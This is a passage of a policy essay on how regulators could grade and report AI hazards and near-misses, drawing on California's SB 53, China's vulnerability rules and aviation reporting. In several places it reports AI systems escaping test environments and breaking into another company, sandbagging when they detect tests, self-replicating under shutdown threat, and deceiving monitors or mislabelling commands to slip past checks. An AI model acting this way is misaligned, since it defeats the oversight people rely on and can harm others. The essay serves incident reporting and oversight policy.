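Ortega would require the provider to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovery, and the agency could coordinate containment. The agency could examine the model to find the cause, then require every relevant provider to fix the same weakness. Ortega, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, modelled these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

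Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the proposal, explains the choice of definition. If the definition is too narrow, the agency misses threats. If it is too wide, staff waste time on false alarms, and if it is too complicated, an attacker can do more damage while the company works out whether to report. A written list of claims should help the company work this out faster, because it has already decided what it is relying on.

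The summary describes an incident as something that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim. This is a stricter test than the paper's, because a claim can become weaker without the whole argument failing. Under the paper's wording, a provider might have to report every test result that made it slightly less confident, whereas under the summary's it might report only when the argument failed.

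That difference suggests a way to derive grades from the definition, which has none of its own. An event could be graded "general" if it weakens a claim that has plenty of other support, and "particularly major" if it leaves the top claim with no support. Raters would judge how much of a written argument still held, which seems easier than estimating the probability of an epidemic.

The result would depend heavily on how the provider had worded its case. If the provider of the grid's agent had claimed that the agent never issues dangerous commands, the blocked command in Case B would weaken that claim. But if it had claimed only that the permission check stops dangerous commands, the same event would support the claim. A good case would make both claims, so that a near-miss always weakened one of them.

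The definition doesn't fit Opus 4 well. Anthropic couldn't have claimed that the model lacked weapons skills, so its safety case would have had to rely on the classifiers. Anthropic's uncertainty would have been part of that case from the start, and no event would have weakened it until somebody got past the classifiers. The definition would fit Case C better, because a provider that had claimed its model doesn't replicate without being asked would have to report the Shanghai results, even though outsiders produced them.

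The proposal covers only models available to the public, although Ortega notes that providers could also write cases for models they use internally. The duty to report falls on AI providers, but in Case B the power company would know about the command first. Ortega acknowledges that companies building on a model, and its users, may also need a way to report.

### An escalation test for near-misses

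*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The procedure applies eight criteria in a fixed order and has three possible results: "escalate" (countries must coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or help) and "discard" (no international response is necessary).

The first two criteria remove events that AI did not help cause and events outside the procedure's scope. Any of three events then triggers immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed: a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone has taken a model's weights, or a developer has lost control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how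 many people catch it.

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that justify acting this early: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm that follows. For example, Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that the developer who first notices a theft of model weights is unlikely to see what the thief later does with the model.

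The remaining criteria are whether the event belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it could cross borders and whether anyone could reverse it, plus a final criterion for near-misses. A narrowly averted incident leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries may share. A near-miss alone can't go beyond an alert, however bad the outcome would have been. The nuclear scale has a similar cap.

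The researchers worked through ten incidents by hand, asking at each step what evidence people would have had at the time. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to nothing:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
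| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near-miss |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |

At Moltbook the researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use like passwords. The actual harm scored 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but criminals with the same access could have raised it to 4 or 5. This qualified Moltbook for an alert under the near-miss criterion, and Case B would probably qualify too if other grids used the same agent.

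The ricin result is less reassuring because the investigators didn't know whether a chatbot had helped, and under the procedure that was a reason to stop. A floor for weak evidence would keep an uncertain case open until someone has checked. It would also bring in more false alarms, but that seems acceptable for a possible weapons plot.

Case A would probably not set off the immediate trigger, which is meant for when a developer sees a model giving help in real use. Case A comes earlier, when a test shows that the model may be able to help.

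Gomez and colleagues are most critical of rules that assess every event separately. One fake image might score 2 or 3, while millions assessed together might reach 4 or 5. The European Union's rules for financial firms already require a bank to combine computer failures that have the same cause. The Chinese Guide has no such rule for grading. Ten grids could each have one command blocked in the same week, and each operator would have a separate event and no harm to report.

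Some harms are ongoing rather than separate events. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If a regulator treated this as an incident, it would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and issue an alert when losses exceed it. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in how common or severe a harm was. That would require agreed categories and continuous data from several developers, and neither exists yet.

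The same idea could work for hazards. A grid operator could count blocked commands and report a rise from one a year to one a week, even if the check stopped them all.

The test covered only ten incidents, and other people might have judged them differently. The severity results are also slightly confusing. The fake images and the psychological harm both escalated at the severity criterion, which requires a score of at least 4, yet neither reached 4 in any single category of harm on the written scale. The researchers presumably relied on their overall judgement. They say that the scale has no way of combining several moderate harms, which is also a weakness of the Chinese Guide.

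### California's triggers

At least one law in force already requires reports about AI hazards that have harmed no one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, as given in the AI law database entry AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Only three require harm: the theft or alteration of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control "causing death or bodily injury".

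The fourth does not. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring. Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count, and the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If a model disguised its activity from the company's monitors, the company might have to report the deception even if nothing else had gone wrong.

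The final condition still requires a forecast. A catastrophic risk under the law is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That sum is about 70 times China's threshold for a particularly major incident. The company must decide whether the deception shows that the risk has increased materially, though it doesn't have to estimate the probability.

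SB 53 has no grades, but its two reporting deadlines work a little like them, and the shorter one depends on the harm an incident may soon cause. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

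The law also requires large developers to send the office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, even when there has been no incident. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office accepts these summaries and incident reports through its reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

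These duties suit Case A quite well. A company in Anthropic's position wouldn't have an incident, but it would have to publish a summary of what its assessment found. Case C wouldn't count as an incident because it took place inside an evaluation and the agents didn't clearly deceive anyone. Case B would count only if the agent had deceived its developer and the deception met the law's other conditions. It wouldn't count if the agent had openly issued a disastrous command because it misread an instruction.

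In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings the following month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). California decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's article for a San Francisco news site, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

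The law's wording suggests why. Nobody died or was injured, and a model can get around its restrictions without deceiving anyone. China's definition of an incident might have covered this case more easily, because it includes damage to networks and data and doesn't require an injury. Officials would still have had to find a bad effect on society or the economy.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order an emergency shutdown. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments".

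California also has yet to decide how to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, discusses this choice among others. Reporting triggers determine what officials hear about, but officials will need something like a grade to decide which report to read first.

### Tests that find too little

All these methods depend on knowing what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its barriers work. Most of that knowledge comes from tests, which can miss a lot.

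Their results also go out of date. In a study that AI Safety in China covered in late 2025, researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions tested seven leading models on simulated computer networks. The models managed some simple attacks that exploited a single flaw. They did much worse on networks with several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks.

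Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The Shanghai result may have been right about the seven models it covered, since the intrusion involved newer ones. But a rater who relied on it in July 2026 would have set the starting grade far too low. A grade based on a capability test should therefore name the model and the date, and lapse when a more capable model replaces that model.

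Safeguards can also hide capabilities. A model that refuses to write attack code may score badly on a hacking test even though it could write the code. For this reason, OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards during its evaluations, according to its technical report on the incident. This measures capability better but leaves fewer barriers in place during the test. OpenAI also concluded that the protections in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Those protections were not in place during the internal tests, so a rater would have been wrong to count them there. The procedure above therefore counts a barrier only where it is switched on.

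A model may also behave differently because it has noticed the test. TC260's September 2026 framework cites models that deliberately performed worse in that situation. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals the tendency in 90 percent of the models that have it, with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

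(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test catches only 45 percent of them, and a clean result leaves this chance:

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 5.8%

The danger is about five times as likely as the rater thinks. The Guide's money thresholds rise four- or fivefold from one grade to the next, so under the expected-loss method this one mistake would make the grade at least one step too low.

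A test that reveals a hazard is stronger evidence than one that finds none. A model that writes working attack code in a test can clearly do so, but a model that fails may have lacked the right tools or instructions, or may not have tried. Raters should therefore raise a grade after one alarming test but require several different kinds of test before lowering it. In Case C, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies only when something threatened to shut its service down, so tests without such a threat would have missed the problem.

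### Barriers that fail together

Engineers who test each barrier separately can still overestimate how much protection the barriers give together. Suppose a power company adds a human reviewer to the permission check in Case B, and each misses one dangerous command in ten. If they fail independently, both will miss one dangerous command in 100. But if the reviewer reads a summary written by the agent, and the check relies on the agent's own label for each command, an agent that describes a shutdown as routine maintenance may get past both. The share of dangerous commands that both miss could then be close to one in ten.

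AI systems have several weaknesses of this kind. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both copies could misunderstand the same instruction. In the OpenAI tests, agents unexpectedly began communicating with one another, so a regulator should be wary of assuming that several agents will act separately. Unlike a broken generator, a capable agent might also look for the weakest barrier and keep trying to get past it.

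OpenAI described warning events in May and early July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and concluded that its security controls had to be independent of one another. A rater who graded each early event alone might reasonably have assumed that the remaining controls would hold. Considering the events together would have given the rater more reason to check whether the controls shared a weakness, and to stop lowering the severity by one grade for each control until engineers had tested them as a group.

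## Would grading hazards make developers look less or report less?

A power company can easily keep quiet about a blocked command, though it couldn't hide a blackout affecting 12 million people. A developer can also avoid learning about its model's weapons skills by never testing for them. If a high grade brings fines, delays or officials taking charge, companies have a reason to report less and test less. China's experience with software flaws suggests that compulsory reporting doesn't stop people from looking for them. The records of Chinese mines and American airlines give reason for caution about punishing companies for what they report.

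### What a finding costs the developer

Some invented figures show how a grade could discourage testing. Suppose a developer can run either a careful or a weak test for weapons skills. Finding a hazard before release saves the developer RMB 50 million in lawsuits and emergency repairs, but a high grade costs it RMB 40 million by delaying the release.

| RMB million | Careful test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
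| Chance of finding a hazard | 10% | 2% |
| Expected saving | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of the test | 2 | 0.5 |
| Net gain if findings get no grade | 3 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of the grade | 4 | 0.8 |
| Net gain if findings get a high grade | −1 | −0.3 |

The developer runs the careful test if hazards are not graded, but grading makes both tests lose money, so the developer runs neither. Real developers also test because they care about safety or their reputation, but grading still pushes them toward testing less.

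Requiring the test by law, the usual reply, helps, but if the law lets the developer choose the method, the weak test becomes the cheapest way to comply. Cutting the cost of the grade to RMB 10 million would make the careful test worth RMB 2 million to the developer again, even without a legal duty to test.

Regulators could also choose the tests themselves. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues suggest that China could make developers run the Shanghai laboratory's suite of risk evaluations on new frontier models and report the results. They also cite researchers who warn that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially. A company can run every required test and still put little effort into getting dangerous answers out of its model.

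Developers would find outside testers harder to avoid. Many leading Chinese models have weights that anyone can download, so a university with enough computing power can test them without asking the developer. Outsiders can therefore find hazards like Case A, a model's possible weapons skills, more easily in China than it first appears. Case B, the blocked grid command, is different because only the power company has the log and nobody can produce a near-miss on demand. For hazards like this, a duty to keep logs and show them to inspectors would be more useful than a duty to test.

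### Software flaws since 2021

China already requires companies to report one kind of hazard, security flaws in network products, before it causes harm. The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that a supplier of hardware or software must check a suspected flaw immediately, repair it promptly and report it to the industry ministry within two days. Having a flaw is not an offence, but a supplier that breaks these rules and refuses to correct the problem, or causes serious consequences, can be fined between RMB 50,000 and RMB 500,000.

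Under these rules, companies that only use the product must repair flaws but needn't report them. The rules encourage outside researchers to report flaws but don't require it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the supplier has dealt with it unless the authorities agree. They also may not pass unpublished details to anyone overseas except the supplier.

The first well-known case made the duty look wider. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component. By some estimates, the flaw left a tenth of digital systems vulnerable. The researcher privately told the foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal good practice. The industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues,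 2022) could not establish whether the ministry had relied on the new rules or on a clause in the partnership contract, but other researchers had reason to be nervous in either case.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent* predicted that the world would lose an important source of information about flaws, and that private rewards for finding them in China would almost certainly end.

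Scott and colleagues looked for a fall in vulnerability reports from Chinese researchers and found a smaller and less consistent effect than expected. Part of their evidence came from the credits that five large vendors publish with their security fixes, according to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, counted reports to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme from 2017 to 2023 and found that Chinese researchers had contributed 27 percent of the world total.

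These counts depend on very few people. The company Cyber Kunlun made over 40 percent of China's reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023, and one researcher, Yuki Chen, made over 60 percent of Cyber Kunlun's. So at least about a quarter of China's reports came from one person. If Chen had retired in September 2021, analysts could easily have attributed the resulting drop in reports to the new law.

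Public disclosure inside China fell in at least one area. A national database of flaws in industrial control systems, such as the equipment that runs power grids, published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, think its operators were probably waiting for flaws to be fixed before publishing them. They also describe a foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry's system but heard nothing back about flaws others had found in its products. Over the same period, the company received far fewer reports from China.

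More recent evidence is mildly reassuring. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, checked whether China had further restricted the disclosure of flaws after April 2026, when Anthropic gave some large American firms early access to a model very good at finding them. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after that date, and more independent researchers were credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. These increases can't show how much they would have published without the 2021 rules. Edwards, in *Red Vulns Rising*, found that China's databases largely mirror the international list, although about 1,400 flaws appeared in the Chinese databases first, often several months earlier.

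Compulsory reporting with a small fine for concealment evidently doesn't stop researchers from looking for software flaws. But they earn money and fame from the flaws they find in other companies' products. A developer gets neither for finding a dangerous skill in its own model, so the result probably applies only partly to AI developers.

### Who else reads the report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) alleges that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, exploits flaws that people have reported to the government. Cary and Del Rosso traced a possible route by which these reports reach the agency. The industry ministry must share its reports with the police and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a state security bureau.

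The intelligence agency also oversees a separate, voluntary database. In 2023 the database had 151 partner companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership rules that these companies had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2017 that the database's operators seemed to delay publishing serious flaws while hackers used them.

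The evidence on the compulsory reports is weaker. Microsoft said in 2022 that the new rules had "likely" contributed to a rise in previously unknown flaws used by hackers based in China, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso show that the intelligence agency could obtain the reports, which is serious in itself, but they don't show that it used any particular one. The system could also help defenders, because security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect an attack before a fix was ready.

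The Chinese government says the rules are meant to prevent security risks and to standardise how people find, report, repair and publish flaws, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021). Beijing also regularly denies sponsoring cyberattacks and says China is a major victim of them. The rules forbid anyone to use a flaw to endanger network security, but enforcement of this ban has been uneven. Benincasa describes a team of about 100 people at the online retailer Pinduoduo who looked for flaws in Android phones to spy on users. The company broke up the team but faced no penalty from regulators.

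AI developers could have the same worry about hazard reports. A report that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks would help both officials who protect networks and officials who attack them. A developer that suspected its report would be used for attacks might report late or describe the finding vaguely, and a foreign developer would have even more reason to do so.

### Hidden accidents and protected reports

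China grades workplace accidents mainly by deaths. Three deaths make an accident relatively major, ten make it major and thirty make it particularly major. Each step brings investigators from a higher level of government, so managers and local officials have a strong reason to keep the count below the next threshold.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a related threshold in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). From 2004 the central government gave each province annual ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotions. Far more provinces reported deaths just below a ceiling than just above it, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. The incentives may still have saved lives, since reported deaths fell faster in provinces that also held city officials responsible, but that fall is hard to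 interpret because the people reporting deaths had a motive to leave some out.

Late reporting can be as harmful as a false figure. In January 2021 an explosion at a gold mine in Qixia, Shandong province, trapped 22 workers, of whom 11 survived. The accident went unreported to higher authorities for about 30 hours.

Some Chinese mine owners have managed to hide deaths, even though deaths leave bodies and families behind. A worrying test result leaves only a file, so a developer who hides one is much less likely to be caught. Heavy penalties for concealment would therefore deter developers less than mine owners.

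The United States dealt with a similar problem in aviation by protecting people who report. In December 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

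The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, pays for the system but does not see who sent a report. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database, and they issue alerts about urgent dangers.

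The aviation regulator can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, but it can still learn of the mistake from another source. If it does, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the person reported within ten days, the mistake was not deliberate, and the person has had no violation in the past five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. Some people surely file mainly to protect themselves, and because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't measure how often a given mistake happens. Even so, it seems very unlikely that as many people would report their errors to the office that could suspend their licences.

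An AI version couldn't rely as heavily on removing names. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of developers with the most capable models, so a report about a new model's weapons skills would practically identify the developer. Confidentiality would work better for individual employees, or for the many companies that use AI agents.

### Article 11 and hazards

Article 11 of the Chinese Reporting Measures also offers some leniency. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported as required may receive a lighter punishment or, in Zhong Lun's reading, none.

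The grid operator in Case B would struggle to use this. Its working permission check counts as a protective measure, but there was no incident to handle and no harm to reduce. The Measures also don't require a report, so it is unclear what reporting "as required" would mean. A generous official could say that the check had reduced the harm to zero, but the company's lawyers could not promise that an official would take that view.

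Reporting could also expose the company to legal risk. It would have to tell a regulator that its agent had tried to black out 12 million people. The regulator might reasonably ask why the agent had that much access, and could fine the company for weak security even though the power stayed on. If the same agent caused a real blackout a year later, the voluntary report would prove that the company had known about the problem.

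Chinese operators can get leniency only after an incident has occurred, whereas an accident costs American pilots their immunity. The Chinese approach makes sense as a way to limit damage during a crisis, but it gives operators little reason to report problems before one.

The rest of the Measures have the same limit. Operators must contractually require outside maintenance and security firms to tell them about incidents, and the Measures, in China Law Library's translation, encourage other organisations and individuals to report major incidents. Neither provision covers a supplier that notices a dangerous fault in the grid's agent before the fault causes damage.

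### What AI developers disclose now

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Outsiders can't tell whether the other ten ran tests privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did, or ran none.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared what leading developers had promised to tell governments as of November 2025:

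| Developer | Commitment on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a US government body if a model requires more than its second level of protection |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None listed, though the law requires reports of unlawful content and misuse |

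Both promises have gaps. In Case A, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 required the stronger protections, so its promise arguably didn't apply, though it announced the decision anyway. If Google DeepMind found a dangerous skill but decided that its safeguards were good enough, it would not have promised to tell anyone.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, told the institute that it had contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber ones, and a protocol for reaching them within 24 hours. This would let it report a dangerous finding quickly, but it has not published a commitment about which findings it would report.

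Several American developers also share information with each other through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their agreement covers "capabilities of concern" as well as flaws and threats, but the institute could not find out how they use it. Companies may be more open with competitors who face the same problem than with a regulator. This sharing helps other developers add safeguards, but it does not include the power companies and hospitals that use their models.

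### Too many reports

If the penalty for hiding a hazard is high and reporting one has no downside, companies may report everything. The China National Vulnerability Database gives some idea of the possible volume. Its weekly bulletin for 6–12 January 2025 records 6,039 flaws reported in the systems of government bodies, companies and other institutions, down from 22,622 the week before. That week, staff had regional centres check and deal with 557 cases at important local organisations, and notified major industries such as banking and energy of only one.

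AI agents could easily produce more. A permission check at a large company might block hundreds of commands a day, nearly all of them trivial, such as an attempt to open the wrong folder. A duty to report every blocked command would make the one from the power grid hard to find. A sensible rule would require individual reports only for commands that could have caused at least a relatively major incident, and a periodic count of the rest.

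More reports don't always overwhelm the people who have to act on them. In Mosk's study, the American firms with early access to Anthropic's model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms, yet took no longer to repair reported flaws. But these firms were some of the world's richest technology companies and could fix their own code, while a provincial cyberspace office with 500 AI test results couldn't repair any of the models.

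### Reports that are dangerous themselves

A full report on Case A might include the exact questions that got a model to explain nerve agents, which would give instructions to anyone who stole it. Collecting such reports in one place makes them more worth stealing. When the European Union proposed that software publishers report unrepaired flaws within 24 hours, senior figures from over 50 organisations objected that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live database of those flaws, according to Benincasa.

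Evidence from software flaws suggests that publishing a flaw can be fairly safe once a repair is available. Mosk found no sign that attackers had exploited the extra flaws that American firms disclosed. The share of American firms' flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But a dangerous skill in an AI model may have no repair. If a developer has already released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and announcing what the model can do may mainly help people who want to misuse it.

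The first report rarely needs to include the dangerous details. For Case A, a regulator needs to know which model and what kind of weapon are involved, how strong the evidence is, and which safeguards are in place. The developer can keep the questions and answers on its own secure machines and let a few specialists inspect them there. Case B is easier still, because other grid operators need only a warning to disconnect the same agent.

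### Making it safer to report

A separate channel would address the fear of punishment and part of the fear of misuse. The body that receives hazard reports should not be the one that fines the company, and the law should restrict which other agencies can see the reports. A separate route for sensitive AI findings would have a precedent, because the Reporting Measures already send incidents involving state secrets through their own channel. China would find it harder to convince people that the intelligence agency couldn't read the reports. Foreign developers would probably remain sceptical whatever the law said.

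Protecting operators that report hazards promptly would fill the gap in Article 11. The rule could exempt an operator from punishment for a hazard, and for what its report reveals about the hazard, if the operator reports quickly and truthfully and fixes the problem. Deliberate violations and concealment should still bring penalties, as they do in aviation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a weaker protection, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

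A developer immune from fines could still lose a lot of money if a finding stopped a release. In the invented example, delay was the entire cost of the grade. Regulators could reduce that cost by letting a developer release the model with stronger safeguards when those are good enough, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. When they aren't, the developer will still have a reason to look less carefully for hazards, and only tests chosen or run by outsiders can do much about that.

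Delaying publication would limit the spread of dangerous details. The 2021 rules already make researchers wait for a fix before they publish a software flaw. For AI hazards that have no fix, the regulator could publish the general finding and leave out the method. It should set a date for reviewing what it has withheld. Otherwise, reports that are merely embarrassing could stay secret for as long as dangerous ones.
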